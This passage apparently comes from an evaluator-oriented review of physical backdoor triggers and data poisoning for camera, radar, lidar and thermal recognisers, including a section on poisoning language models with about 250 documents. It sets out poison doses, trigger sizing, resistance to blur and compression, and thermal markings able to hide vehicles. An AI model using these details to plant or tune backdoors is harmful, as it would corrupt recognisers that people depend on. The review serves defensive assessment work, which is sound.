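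Wenger and colleagues, however, found that real objects set off a backdoor about as often as the pasted images used to train it. They pasted sunglasses and bandanas onto clean face photographs, trained a model on those, and tested it with people wearing the real items. But most of the photographs were well-lit, straight-on headshots, and both triggers cover a large part of the face. A small mark on a vehicle several kilometres away is a much harder case.

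Pasting a bright spot into a radar image reproduces little of how a real reflector would appear. In a simulated evasion attack, Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, calculate the echo from a metal corner reflector at each viewing angle, pass it through the same processing that forms a radar image, and add the result to a recorded MSTAR image. Poisoned examples made this way would be closer to real radar images, but adding two images together still omits any echo that bounces between the reflector and the vehicle.

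### How much poison, as a share or as a count

Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, poisoned 5%, 10% and 20% of two sets of small greyscale images, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing. They put a white square in the same corner of each poisoned image and trained three simple classifiers. The attack success rate was between 96.67% and 100%, and raising the poisoned share from 5% to 20% never changed it by more than about two percentage points. Clean accuracy fell by at most 3.3 points.

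These results don't establish that 5% is enough in general. All three doses were above the level at which the attack stops improving, so we can't tell from them where that level is. The trigger was also very easy to learn because it used the same pixels in the same place every time. Even the lowest dose, 5% of 8,000 training pictures, was 400 examples.

Real objects required poisoning a larger share of the training data. Wenger and colleagues had to poison 15% to 25% of their face photographs before success rates leveled off at 98% or more. Earrings reached only 80% at a 40% poisoning rate, and clean accuracy had dropped to 75% by then. But the training set held only about 428 clean photographs, so a 25% rate means roughly 143 poisoned ones, about a third of the smallest number Khan and Abusaqer used.

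*Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), a benchmark of image attacks, held the poisoning rate at 1% while changing the size of the training set and found no consistent trend in success. It concludes that attacks tested on sets of different sizes can't be compared by percentage alone. It also found that backdoor success depends strongly on patch size, so the amount of poisoned data is meaningful only for a trigger of a given size.

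Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, studied models that learn from captioned images. Poisoning 300 of 3 million images with a small corner patch gave a 50% success rate. They also tested a simpler attack, which uses no trigger and makes the model misname one particular image. It succeeded 40% of the time with three poisoned images in 3 million, and 20% of the time with 15 in a different set of 15 million. They conclude that the larger set was not much harder to poison, but five times as many poisoned images succeeded half as often there, so the extra clean data may have diluted them.

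The largest experiment of this kind used text. Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, using poisoned documents to teach them to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 2025). About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size, although the largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The attack failed with 100 documents.

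| Experiment | Trigger | Poisoned examples | Share of training data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and Abusaqer | White square, fixed corner | 400 | 5% | 96.7% to 100% |
| Wenger and colleagues | Real worn objects | About 143 | 25% | 98% to 100% for six of seven objects |
| Carlini and Terzis | Patch, fixed corner | 300 | 0.01% | 50% |
| Souly and colleagues | Phrase in text | 250 | 0.00016% of the text, largest model | Gibberish after the phrase |

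The counts differ by a factor of three and the shares by a factor of more than 100,000, which favours the count as the better guide. But the strongest evidence for the count, from Souly and colleagues, concerns text, and their trigger is the same string in every document. A reflector or a warm panel looks different in every image. If the model has to learn each view more or less separately, the count per view may be what matters, and nobody has measured that for military sensors.

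The share of poisoned images still matters to the defender because it affects how easily an inspection finds them. Two hundred and fifty poisoned images would be 9% of the usual MSTAR training set and 0.13% of the 194,324 images in Liu and colleagues' replacement for it.

### What a 5% dose means for MSTAR

Lemeire and colleagues list MSTAR's images by vehicle and by incidence angle, which is measured from the vertical, so the usual training set of 2,747 images is listed at 73 degrees. It has 232 to 299 images of each of the ten vehicles, taken from all the way around. Neighbouring images of one vehicle are therefore only 1.2 to 1.6 degrees apart on average in azimuth, the horizontal part of the aspect angle.

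An attacker who poisons 5% of this set marks about 137 images. If the target label is "truck" and the attacker divides the marked images evenly among the other nine vehicles, each vehicle gets about 15, or one for every 24 degrees of azimuth.

| Poisoning rate | Poisoned images | Per non-target vehicle | Spacing in azimuth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 27 | 3 | 120° |
| 5% | 137 | 15 | 24° |
| 10% | 275 | 31 | 12° |
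| 20% | 549 | 61 | 6° |

These spacings assume the attacker chose evenly spaced angles. If a script picks the 15 images at random, as researchers often do, the largest gap around a vehicle will average close to 80 degrees. A backdoor might then work on a tank seen from the front but fail on the same tank seen from the side, and an average success rate would hide the difference.

The spacing matters more the faster the trigger's appearance changes as the radar moves round it. Suppose the model recognises a trigger only within 5 degrees of an angle it saw in training on that vehicle. Fifteen evenly spaced images then cover 150 of the 360 degrees, so the attack works from about 42% of directions. If the trigger looks much the same on every vehicle, the model can combine what it learned from all nine, and 137 images could cover the whole circle with gaps of less than 3 degrees. A mark added by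 computer to the same pixels of every image looks the same from every direction, which is one reason to expect it to need fewer examples than a real reflector would. A reflector's echo depends on the direction of the radar, and Lemeire and colleagues criticise earlier simulated attacks for assuming that the attacker knows that direction and can point the reflector accordingly.

Camera researchers deal with the problem by poisoning the training data with more views of the trigger. *DETOUR* (2026) uses pictures of a mug taken from several directions and inserts them at different positions and sizes, so that the detector learns to respond to the mug in all of them. To do the same with real radar recordings, an attacker would need a flight around each marked vehicle.

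The same 5% dose is also easier to find than its size suggests. Moving 137 images into the truck class raises its total from 299 to 436, and nearly a third of those would not be trucks. Comparing class totals with the published figures would expose this in MSTAR, but not in a new collection without published figures. Correct-label poisoning does not change the class totals, and a dose of 10% of the truck images is only 30 images, about 1% of the whole set.

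All of the poisoned images in this example also come from one height. MSTAR has images from steeper angles, at 60 and 45 degrees of incidence, for only three of the ten vehicles. The images used to train a backdoor in the usual way therefore don't include the trigger as it appears to a radar flying much higher or closer, and for most of the vehicles MSTAR can't be used to test whether the backdoor would still work.

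## Paint, patches and objects as triggers for cameras

The strongest evidence that real objects can act as triggers comes from cameras, because researchers can easily photograph a person wearing a bandana but cannot add a reflector to a tank in the MSTAR radar images from 1995. Most of this evidence concerns faces, road signs and household objects a few metres away, so an evaluator has to decide how much of it applies to a vehicle seen from a kilometre away or from the air.

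### Seven objects on ten faces

Wenger and colleagues used a phone to take 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers, indoors and outdoors, against varied backgrounds. In 535 of the photographs, the volunteer wore no trigger. In the rest, the volunteer wore one of seven triggers: coloured dot stickers, sunglasses, one of two temporary tattoos, white tape, a bandana or clip-on earrings. The researchers then took three standard image networks already trained on large collections of faces and retrained only the last two layers. They repeated each attack with every volunteer in turn as the target label and averaged the results. The table shows the results with a quarter of the training photographs poisoned.

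| Network | Success, six objects on the face | Clean accuracy, same six | Success, earrings | Clean accuracy, earrings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 98% to 100% | 98% to 100% | 69% | 92% |
| ResNet50 | 95% to 100% | 90% to 100% | 58% | 89% |
| DenseNet | 81% to 98% | 90% to 99% | 85% | 63% |

An unpoisoned network gave the target label to 10% of the photographs with triggers, so the effect comes from the poisoning and not from the objects alone. The 10% also suggests that the count includes photographs of the target person, who is one of ten volunteers. If so, the rates are slightly too high by the definition used here, and the 69% for earrings would be about 66%.

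The earrings failed because of their position rather than their size, since tattoos of about the same size worked well. Heat maps showed that the poisoned network still relied mainly on the face, even in photographs with earrings. To check this, Wenger and colleagues edited the photographs to move the triggers and trained new models. Moving the earrings to the middle of the face raised the attack's success rate on VGG16 from 69% to 99%. Moving the triggers down to the neck lowered it from 99% to 81% for the sunglasses and from 98% to 72% for the bandana.

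DenseNet's attack success rate, by contrast, stayed between 86% and 100% with the triggers off the face, but its clean accuracy fell to between 63% and 82%. The researchers think that when a network makes little use of the trigger, it instead learns to link features of the poisoned faces with the target label, and so mislabels ordinary photographs too. The model's owner would probably notice such low accuracy.

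A trigger may not have to sit on the object in every kind of recogniser. The layers that Wenger and colleagues did not retrain had learned from faces, so they may have been poor at detecting anything else. A vehicle recogniser trained from scratch can learn a lot from the surroundings, as Shaya's test with the vehicles erased from MSTAR images showed.

Two smaller experiments went beyond posed photographs. In one, the researchers filmed volunteers wearing the bandana in a new place with a different phone, and the network gave 95% of the faces taken from the video the target label. In the other, they put a yellow sticker on everyday objects such as mugs and backpacks, and the attack's success rate reached about 90% once they poisoned more than 5% of the training images. The second result is weaker than it looks because the clean images came from ImageNet, while the researchers took the stickered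 ones around their own homes or offices. The network could have learned to recognise the setting or the camera instead of the sticker, and the researchers report no test on their own photographs without the sticker.

Objects that resemble a physical trigger can also set off the backdoor. Wenger and colleagues photographed volunteers in 26 other accessories, such as hats, scarves and masks, and more than half of these set off the bandana backdoor over 50% of the time. The sunglasses backdoor was more selective, with an average activation rate of 20%, but only because three volunteers wore ordinary glasses in the clean photographs. Without those three people in the training data, all 15 other pairs of sunglasses tested set off the backdoor every time. A trigger's precision therefore depends on whether the clean data contains similar objects.

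### When the trigger moves or changes brightness

Li and colleagues tested how much a digital trigger depends on keeping the same position and appearance. They poisoned classifiers of very small photographs with a three-by-three-pixel square in one corner, then changed the square at test time. Moving it by two or three pixels cut the attack success rate from 100% to below 50%. Darkening its grey pixels also cut success sharply, but brightening them had little effect.

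Changing the whole image had the same result. A left-right flip reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to about 1%, and so did shrinking the image by four pixels and padding the edge. A clean-label attack still worked after the flip because its trigger was symmetrical, but not after the shrinking and padding.

Most of the weakness disappeared when Li and colleagues randomly flipped and shrank the poisoned images during training. The square then succeeded 100% of the time after either flipping or shrinking, and the clean-label attack succeeded 86% to 99% of the time. These figures don't cover a darker square. The researchers also printed some of the images and photographed them from near and far. The ordinary backdoor failed, while the one trained on varied triggers worked on every picture shown. They showed only a handful of photographs and gave no count or measured distances, so the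 digital results are stronger evidence.

An evaluator can't rely on a classifier's preprocessing to disable a trigger, because the result depends on what the attacker did in training. If the poisoned data contains the trigger in only one position and size, a small shift in how the pre-screener crops the vehicle could break the attack.

### Generated objects and real ones

Wang and colleagues automated the slow work of making poisoned images. A language model suggested objects that would look natural in the images, an image generator added them, and a third model rejected images where the object was missing or out of place. The triggers included a red flower in photographs of dogs and nuts in photographs of food.

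They tested the poisoned classifiers on digitally edited images, on photographs of printed copies of those images, and on new photographs containing the real object. The table gives results for one network with 5% of the training images poisoned.

| Trigger | Edited file | Printed and photographed again | Real object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted black-and-white patch, dogs | 99.6% | 0% | – |
| Pasted black-and-white patch, food | 99.6% | 6.7% | – |
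| Generated red flower, dogs | 95.7% | 97.6% | 65% |
| Generated nuts, food | 93.9% | 93.3% | 60% |

The pasted patch is the clearest example here of a digital result that does not hold up when the images are printed and photographed. The printed tests were small, though. The percentages match whole numbers out of 42 dog pictures and 30 food pictures, so 97.6% is probably 41 of 42. Printing also degraded the pictures in general. For the model poisoned with nuts, clean accuracy on the food images fell from 84.3% before printing to 66.7% after.

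The gap between the last two columns matters more for a real attack. A printed picture of a generated flower tests whether the trigger still works after being printed and photographed, but not whether the model responds the same way to a real flower. With real objects, the attack success rate ranged from 59% to 68% across all triggers and both networks at a 5% poisoning rate. It reached 81% to 100% only when 30% of the images were poisoned, which few attackers could manage. Each figure comes from 100 photographs, and the main results don't separate distances or angles.

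Wang and colleagues also attacked a detector, using a real lemon or beach ball as a trigger meant to affect every object in the picture. In 100 photographs per trigger, the version that hid objects removed 97% to 99% of them from the output, and the version that changed labels caused 70% to 80% to be reported as aeroplanes. According to the researchers, hiding worked better because most of the boxes a detector considers during training contain only background, which gives it many more examples for learning to ignore something than to rename it. In *BadDet+*, data-only attacks were better at changing labels than at hiding single objects on two of the three detectors. Which error is easier to cause therefore probably depends on the detector and on whether the trigger affects one object or the whole scene.

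Without a clean detector's results on the same photographs, it is hard to tell how many objects would have been missed anyway. Here too, a pasted patch did worse after printing. Its disappearance rate fell from 95% to 80% and its relabelling rate from 76% to 27%.

### Fluorescent ink on road signs

A sticker on a sign stays visible until somebody removes it. Two recent studies used ink that is transparent until an ultraviolet lamp shines on it, so the attacker can choose when the trigger appears. In *FRBAT*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) poisoned 5% of the training images with simulated ink patterns. They then photographed a sign on a tripod on a closed test road from 1 to 4 metres away, at up to 25 degrees to either side.

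At 1 and 2 metres, 90% to 100% of attempts succeeded by day and by night. By day at 3 and 4 metres, the lamp could not make the pattern clearly visible, and the researchers gave no success rate. At night, the success rate was still 90% to 100% at 3 metres, but ranged from 50% to 100% at 4 metres, depending on the angle. All the figures are multiples of 10%, which suggests about ten attempts at each position.

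In *FIGhost*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) took 104 photographs of signs 60 cm wide, with the camera and the lamp both 5 metres away. The attack succeeded 94% to 100% of the time across two detectors and two vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. The attack could hide a sign, change its meaning or make a blank sign look like a stop sign.

Daylight may explain part of the difference. Yuan and colleagues kept the light at 1,000 lux, roughly the level of an overcast day, and bright sun can be a hundred times stronger. They also assumed an attacker who controls the whole training process, whereas Wu and colleagues assumed one who can only poison data.

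Success fell significantly beyond 20 metres because the sign became too small in the image. Yuan and colleagues argue that this hardly matters on the road, since a car acts on a sign only when close to it. That argument doesn't hold for most military uses, where the recogniser is supposed to work before anyone gets close. With the same camera, an object a kilometre away would have to be 30 metres wide to look as large as that sign did at 20 metres. A longer lens would help, but nobody in these studies tried one.

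### A panel for a laser-ranging sensor

A lidar sensor sends out pulses of laser light and times the echoes to produce a cloud of points, each with a position and a brightness. A trigger for lidar needs a surface that returns light in a recognisable way, and the surface's colour matters only as far as it affects the returned light.

In *MOBA*, Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues (2026) compared surfaces that look alike to the human eye. Shiny metal reflects a laser beam like a mirror, so the light usually misses the sensor unless the surface faces it squarely. A rough, matt surface scatters light in all directions, so some always returns to the sensor. The researchers added a simulated A4-sized panel with a matt coating to a public driving dataset and trained detectors on it. They tested the detectors on about 500 recordings of a real car with a real panel on its rear window, at various distances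 and angles.

Attacks with the coated panel succeeded 90% to 94% of the time on three lidar-only detectors and 96% of the time on one that combines lidar with a camera. Earlier attacks, rebuilt with the same panel, reached 34% to 50% on the lidar-only detectors. On the combined detector, success depended strongly on the material, at 78% with copper, 37% with aluminium and 46% to 51% with three kinds of plain paper.

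It is unclear what those numbers measure. The main experiments aimed to make the detector draw a box that was too small, and Chaturvedi and colleagues define success as the proportion by which the box shrinks. By that definition, a rate of 96% would mean that the box had almost vanished. But most of the published figures match whole-number counts out of 49 or 51, such as 47 of 49, which suggests that they are the share of attempts that succeeded. If so, each figure is based on about 50 test objects, not 500. A separate test on one detector aimed to make the car disappear, and it succeeded 95% of the time.

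The paper panels work as a control, like the blank board in Zhu and colleagues' thermal test. If plain paper succeeds in about half the attempts, a good part of the effect may require only some extra surface on the window. The detailed simulation of the coating also added only four percentage points. Success was 96% with that simulation and 92% when the researchers gave the simulated panel random brightness values.

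In the simulation, the number of lidar points along both the panel's height and its width is inversely proportional to distance, so the total falls with the square of the distance. A panel that returns 100 points at 10 metres would return 25 at 20 metres and 4 at 50 metres. The main results pool all distances, so they don't show at what distance the attack stopped working.

### Satellite and aerial images

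Dräger, Xu and Ghamisi wrote in *Backdoor Attacks for Remote Sensing Data with Wavelet Transform* (2022) that the remote-sensing community had rarely studied backdoor attacks. They credit Brewer and colleagues with the first such attack on satellite images, which pasted a white square 25 pixels wide into each poisoned image.

Dräger and colleagues wanted a trigger that people would not see. They used a wavelet transform, a calculation that splits a picture into a coarse version and several layers of fine detail. If $x_{\text{app}}$ is the coarse version of the clean picture and $\tilde{x}_{\text{app}}$ that of a trigger picture, the poisoned picture's coarse version is

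$$x'_{\text{app}} = (1-\alpha)\,x_{\text{app}} + \alpha\,\tilde{x}_{\text{app}},$$

where $\alpha$ sets how strongly the trigger shows. The fine detail stays as it was, so buildings and roads keep their sharp edges. The attack moves every label on to the next class in the list, so it causes errors in general and doesn't aim at one answer. The tasks were naming whole scenes and labelling each pixel by type of ground, not finding vehicles.

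Both attacks insert their triggers digitally. Nobody could build the second trigger on the ground, because it changes the broad pattern of light and shade across the whole scene. A physical version of the first would be a white square 25 pixels wide, so its actual size would depend on the image resolution. At 0.3 metres per pixel, which the best commercial satellites offer, the square would be 7.5 metres wide, longer than a tank's hull. At 0.1 metres per pixel, which a low aircraft or drone can achieve, it would be 2.5 metres wide.

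### How many pixels the trigger gets

The same arithmetic works for any trigger seen from above. If the patch is $w$ metres wide and each pixel covers $g$ metres of ground, the patch spans

$$N = \frac{w}{g}$$

pixels. A patch 0.5 metres wide spans 5 pixels at 0.1 metres per pixel, but only 1.7 at 0.3.

Alignment matters at that size because the edges of the patch rarely line up with the edges of the pixels. A patch 5 pixels wide always fills at least 4 pixels in each direction, so at least 16 pixels show only the patch. A patch 1.7 pixels wide has about a two-in-three chance of filling a whole pixel in each direction, and so a 44% chance of filling any pixel completely. Otherwise, every pixel it touches is a mixture of patch and vehicle, and the model may still detect a light or dark dot but not a pattern.

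Blur removes more. Suppose the lens, the motion of the aircraft and the air together spread each point of light in a bell-shaped curve with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ pixels. The share of the patch's original contrast that remains at its centre is

$$c = \left[\operatorname{erf}\left(\frac{N}{2\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)\right]^2,$$

where erf is the error function, a standard function related to the bell curve. The table uses $\sigma = 1$ pixel, a moderate blur, for the 0.5-metre patch.

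| Ground covered by one pixel | Patch width | Patch area | Contrast left at the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 5 pixels | 25 pixels | 98% |
| 0.2 m | 2.5 pixels | 6.3 pixels | 62% |
| 0.3 m | 1.7 pixels | 2.8 pixels | 35% |
| 0.5 m | 1 pixel | 1 pixel | 15% |

For a camera on the ground, the pixel count depends on the distance $d$, the width of the image in pixels $W$ and the angle of view $\theta$:

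$$N = \frac{w\,W}{2d\tan(\theta/2)}.$$

In an image from a camera with 1,920 pixels across and a 60-degree view, a 0.5-metre patch is 166 pixels wide at 5 metres, the distance in Yuan and colleagues' main test, and 8 pixels wide at 100 metres. But the detector may receive a smaller image. The one that Wang and colleagues attacked takes images 416 pixels wide, and shrinking to that size would leave the patch 36 pixels wide at 5 metres and under 2 at 100. An evaluator should therefore count the patch's pixels in the image that enters the model. If the system instead cuts the full-resolution image into tiles, the patch stays 8 pixels wide at 100 metres.

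### Blur, light, dirt and compression

Large triggers can still work when blur, noise or compression degrades the image. Wenger and colleagues added all three to their test photographs without retraining the models. Attack success stayed high with the sunglasses and bandana, the largest triggers, even where the damage visibly lowered clean accuracy. With some of the smaller objects, success and clean accuracy fell together. A poor image therefore doesn't protect a recogniser, which can fail to identify the vehicle while still responding to the trigger.

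Faint triggers are much more fragile. In similar tests by Wang and colleagues, noise and compression defeated almost all the attacks designed to be invisible, and strong blur also defeated some visible ones. Yuan and colleagues compressed all their images, and their attack still succeeded at least 96% of the time. They attribute this to the trigger not depending on small changes to pixels. By their sizing rule, the fluorescent shape was about a sixth as wide as the sign, or 10 cm, which is about 33 pixels at 5 metres in the example camera above. JPEG, the usual compression method, works on blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and discards fine detail first. A shape 33 pixels wide survives this easily, but a patch 2 pixels wide on a distant vehicle is the kind of detail JPEG discards first.

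Shade can weaken a trigger by darkening it, and Li and colleagues found that darkening did much more harm to triggers than brightening. Strong sunlight can overpower a trigger that produces its own light, as the daytime results for fluorescent ink suggest. Dirt has an effect similar to dimming, because mud brings the patch's colour closer to that of the vehicle and the ground. Chaturvedi and colleagues chose their coating partly because they expected it to keep reflecting through dust and rain, but in their main experiments they compared materials, not clean and dirty panels.

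### From faces and road signs to vehicles

The results on faces and signs show that a network can learn a real object as a trigger, and that varied training examples make the trigger work across changes in position and size. Nothing in that process is specific to faces, so there is no reason to expect vehicle recognisers to be immune, but the success rates may not carry over to them.

Triggers differ in how much of the object they cover, as Dao and colleagues' sunglasses and tennis ball already showed. Wu and colleagues varied the size of their ink pattern on stored images. When it covered 5% of the picture, success was at least 94% on all three sets of road signs. At 1% it was 95% on one set, 53% on another and 6% on the third. A tank's hull seen from above measures about 7 by 3.6 metres, so the 0.5-metre patch covers about 1% of it, the level of coverage at which success varied widely between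 the sets of signs.

A road sign is flat, stands in a known place and faces the traffic, but a mark on one side of a tank is invisible from the other. Wu and colleagues tested angles up to 25 degrees to either side, which cover about a seventh of the directions from which a camera might see a vehicle. The crew may also cover the mark with a net or stowed equipment. The bandana experiment suggests that the net itself could cause trouble for the attacker. If ordinary tarpaulins or markings set off the backdoor, the owner would see vehicles misidentified in routine tests. A more unusual object would avoid this, but people would be more likely to notice it.

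The car that Chaturvedi and colleagues tested is the closest target in these experiments to a military vehicle, but the figures may not transfer. The researchers put the panel on the rear window because glass returns few laser points, so the panel fills an almost empty part of the point cloud. An armoured vehicle returns points from nearly its whole surface, so the same panel would change the brightness of some points but add few new ones, giving the detector much less to learn from.

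## Heated and cooled markings as triggers for thermal cameras

The triggers described so far reflect light differently from their surroundings. A thermal camera hardly responds to visible light, so a trigger for it has to stand out by its temperature or by how well it radiates heat. Researchers have published several evasion attacks on thermal detectors but apparently only one backdoor study, which involved cars and pedestrians.

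### What a thermal camera records

Every surface gives off infrared radiation, and gives off more as it gets warmer. It also reflects infrared from whatever surrounds it. Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *The Heat is On*, put the range that thermal cameras usually measure at wavelengths of 8 to 14 micrometres. If we ignore that limit and count all wavelengths, the radiation leaving a surface is

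$$M = \varepsilon\sigma T^4 + (1-\varepsilon)\sigma T_s^4.$$

Here $T$ is the surface's temperature in kelvin, $T_s$ is the temperature of the surroundings it reflects, and $\sigma$ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant. The emissivity $\varepsilon$, between 0 and 1, measures how well the surface radiates. Most paints have a similar, high emissivity whatever their colour, so black and white squares painted on a vehicle look almost the same to a thermal camera when they are equally warm. The black squares may heat up more in the sun and become visible.

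Bare metal can look colder to a thermal camera than it is. *Infrared Adversarial Car Stickers* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives an emissivity of about 0.1 for aluminium film and 0.8 for a car's body. Suppose that both are at 30°C and reflect surroundings at 10°C. By the formula, the body looks as warm as a perfect radiator at 26°C, and the film as warm as one at 12°C. The film therefore looks 14 degrees colder than the body without being cooled. If the surroundings are also at 30°C, the two surfaces look identical and the camera cannot pick out the marking.

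### The first backdoor in a thermal detector

In *Physical Backdoor* (2024), Yin, Lou and colleagues planted backdoors in three standard detectors, using two public sets of thermal images. Their attacker can alter part of the training data but has no control over the training itself. The physical trigger was an electrically heated signboard that cost less than five dollars to make.

Researchers have tested two attacks. In the object-affecting attack, the trigger appears on an object, and the attacker changes or deletes that object's label. In the range-affecting attack, the trigger appears somewhere in the scene, and the attacker changes or deletes the label of every object of one class within a set distance of it. A single board could then hide all the cars within that distance without touching any of them.

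To poison images by computer, the researchers had to know which grey level a board at a given temperature would produce. They measured the temperatures behind different grey levels in several thermal images and fitted a straight line between the grey level $p$, which runs from 0 to 255, and the fourth power of the temperature:

$$p = aT^4 + b, \qquad a \approx 1.42 \times 10^{-4}.$$

The fitted line uses the fourth power of temperature, as the radiation law above does, but its numbers make sense only if $T$ is in degrees Celsius, and the law needs kelvin. On the fitted line, warming a board from 20°C to 25°C adds 33 grey levels, and warming it from 30°C to 35°C adds 98. Under the radiation law, the second step would be only about 10% bigger than the first. The line therefore describes the images that the researchers measured, including any processing by the camera's software, and there is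 no reason to expect it to hold for another camera. It also reaches the top of the grey scale a little below 40°C, much cooler than an exhaust.

In the digital tests, the attack success rate reached 98.21%. It stayed high under almost every change to the trigger, which makes it the least informative result. Accuracy on clean images did change. The table compares the backdoored detector with an unpoisoned one.

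| Attack and trigger size | Attack success rate | Change in clean accuracy, people | Change in clean accuracy, cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object-affecting, two-fifths of the object's width and height | 98.0% | −0.6 points | −0.9 points |
| Object-affecting, one-fifth | 97.9% | −5.6 points | −3.4 points |
| Object-affecting, one-tenth | 98.1% | −36.0 points | −19.6 points |
| Range-affecting, 100 pixels tall | 96.6% | −1.1 points | −0.9 points |
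| Range-affecting, 10 pixels tall | 91.5% | −19.9 points | −6.8 points |

With a very small trigger, the detector apparently could not tell marked objects from ordinary ones, so it learned to get both wrong. A thermal image has one grey channel and little texture, so a small warm spot looks much like many others. A customer who ran any acceptance test would notice a loss of 36 points. The researchers also found that a trigger close to middle grey damaged clean accuracy, because it differed too little from the object it sat on.

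These results came from a high poisoning rate, normally 20% of the training images. Performance improved greatly as the rate rose from 1% to 2%, and the researchers recommend staying above 2%. The attack worked less well on Faster R-CNN, a detector that first proposes candidate boxes and then classifies them.

For comparison, they poisoned the same kind of detector with the triggers that Chan and colleagues had designed for ordinary cameras. The older triggers changed one object's class in 29.7% of attempts, compared with 97.1% for the thermal triggers. They made one object disappear in 45.4% of attempts, compared with 98.5%. Software inserted both kinds of trigger, so the coloured patterns survived as patterns of grey. A real printed pattern at an even temperature would probably not show up in a thermal image, so the older triggers would do even worse on a real vehicle.

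### The car park and the intersection

For the object-affecting attack, Yin and colleagues fixed a thermal camera to a moving vehicle and drove the same route through a car park with and without heated boards next to randomly chosen cars. For the range-affecting attack, they set the camera at the roadside in a car park and at a traffic intersection, and kept the board at one place and one viewing angle. The attacks succeeded more than 96% of the time on average. This was a staged physical test, but it is still the best evidence that a real warm object can set off a backdoor in a thermal detector.

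Some object-affecting backdoors were trained to respond only when the trigger fell within one band of grey levels, so heating or cooling the board turned the attack on or off. Temperature set the radius of the range-affecting attack. In one digital example, a black trigger affected cars within 80 pixels and a white one affected cars within 160 pixels.

These results are hard to apply to other distances because the paper gives the attack ranges only in pixels. The thermal camera behind a standard public driving dataset has 640 pixels across a 45-degree view. With that camera, a radius of 150 pixels, the paper's usual setting, covers about 10 metres of ground when the board is 50 metres away and 39 metres when it is 200 metres away. A trigger 100 pixels tall requires a board 1.3 metres high at a distance of 10 metres and 13 metres high at 100 metres. A longer lens would change these figures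 in proportion. Without a longer lens, the version of the range-affecting attack that barely reduced clean accuracy works only at close range.

The researchers also measured success over a smaller radius in testing than they used in training, because objects near the edge of the affected area often escaped the attack. This is a problem because it leaves out the cars that the board was least likely to affect, and an attacker who wanted to hide a whole group of vehicles would need to hide those too.

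The published measures cover how often the attack succeeds on triggered images and how accurate the backdoored detector is on clean ones. They do not include how often an unpoisoned detector misses a car with the same heated board next to it, which is needed to distinguish a backdoor from concealment or evasion. The effect is large enough that a backdoor is by far the most likely explanation, but the detector may have missed some of the cars for another reason.

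Nobody seems to have followed this study with a thermal backdoor on armoured vehicles, ships or drones. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* (Aaryan and Zhou, 2026) compares thirteen studies of thermal attacks on self-driving vehicles. The three that concern what a thermal camera perceives are all evasion attacks or attacks on the camera's processing. The survey is selective and omits Yin and colleagues' paper, so it is only weak evidence that thermal backdoors have had little attention since 2024.

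### How the camera's scaling changes the marking

A thermal sensor records much finer steps than the model usually receives. According to Bhupathiraju and colleagues, cameras for vehicles typically produce images with 14 or 16 bits per pixel, and software then converts them to 8 bits, which leaves 256 grey levels. The simplest conversion makes the coldest point in the scene black, the hottest white, and everything else proportional. A marking that is $\Delta T$ degrees warmer than the surface around it then stands out by

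$$\Delta p = 256 \times \frac{\Delta T}{T_{\max} - T_{\min}}$$

grey levels.

If a marking is 10°C warmer than the vehicle and the scene runs from 10°C to 30°C, the difference spans $256 \times 10/20 = 128$ levels, half of the scale. If a truck with a 70°C exhaust then drives into view, the scene covers 60 degrees and the difference spans only $256 \times 10/60$, or about 43 levels. The marking's contrast falls by two thirds although its temperature has not changed.

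The marking's own grey level also changes, which may matter more for a backdoor that responds to only one band of levels. One of Yin and colleagues' digital backdoors worked only when the trigger was between levels 192 and 255. In the scene from 10°C to 30°C, a board at 28°C shows up at about level 230 and would activate it. Once the exhaust appears, the board drops to about level 77, too low to activate it. Nearly all the images in the researchers' datasets ran from 0 to 255, as they would if each were scaled to its own scene. If they were scaled this way, no fixed linear conversion from temperature to grey level can be right for every image.

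Better cameras use more elaborate methods, commonly plateau equalisation, which gives more grey levels to the temperatures that occur most in the image, up to a cap. Bhupathiraju and colleagues found that this method reduces to simple proportional scaling when the scene's temperatures are spread widely enough. At one typical setting of the cap, 19% of the images in a large driving dataset met that condition, as did 35% and 61% of the images in two other datasets.

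In one experiment, a heat lamp at 240°C cut the brightness of a pedestrian in the image by 91% when it was two metres from the camera, and by half when it was 20 metres away. The pedestrian's position in the scene made no difference. Simulating a lamp at 150°C in the driving dataset lowered the average precision of three detectors on pedestrians from between 0.3 and 0.73 to below 0.1.

Nobody had poisoned those detectors, so a hot object can make other objects disappear without a backdoor. This is why the missing control in the car-park tests matters. A signboard is much smaller and probably far cooler than a lamp at 240°C, so it would usually affect the scaling less. On a cold night, however, it could easily be the warmest thing in view.

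A model that receives the sensor's original values would not have this problem. But developers commonly adapt detectors trained on ordinary photographs, which is one reason they convert thermal images to 8 bits. An evaluator should find out which kind of image the recogniser receives, because results from one kind are weak evidence about the other.

### What evasion studies show about the markings themselves

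Evasion studies show which infrared markings a real camera can pick up, and from where, but they cannot show that a model will learn a trigger. *Thermal Topology Collapse*, a 2026 paper on infrared patches, lists light bulbs, heating film, insulating material, and hot and cold packs among the media used in earlier attacks. The bulb board described earlier is one of these. Most of the markings were on people.

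The most relevant of these experiments is by Zhu and colleagues, who used real cars. They photographed a car with its engine running through an infrared camera, built a three-dimensional model from the pictures, and computed shapes that would hide it from a detector. They then cut the shapes out of aluminium film and stuck them on two cars. Across various angles, distances and scenes, the detector missed the cars 91.49% of the time, compared with 6.21% when the film was cut into random shapes and 0.66% when there was no film.

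The random film shapes raise an unpoisoned detector's error rate by less than six percentage points. If a poisoned detector failed on nearly every car with film on it, then by the subtraction described earlier, almost all of the failures would be due to the poisoning. The experiment also shows that an infrared marking needs no power supply, so the lack of a heater on a vehicle is no reason to dismiss a claimed trigger.

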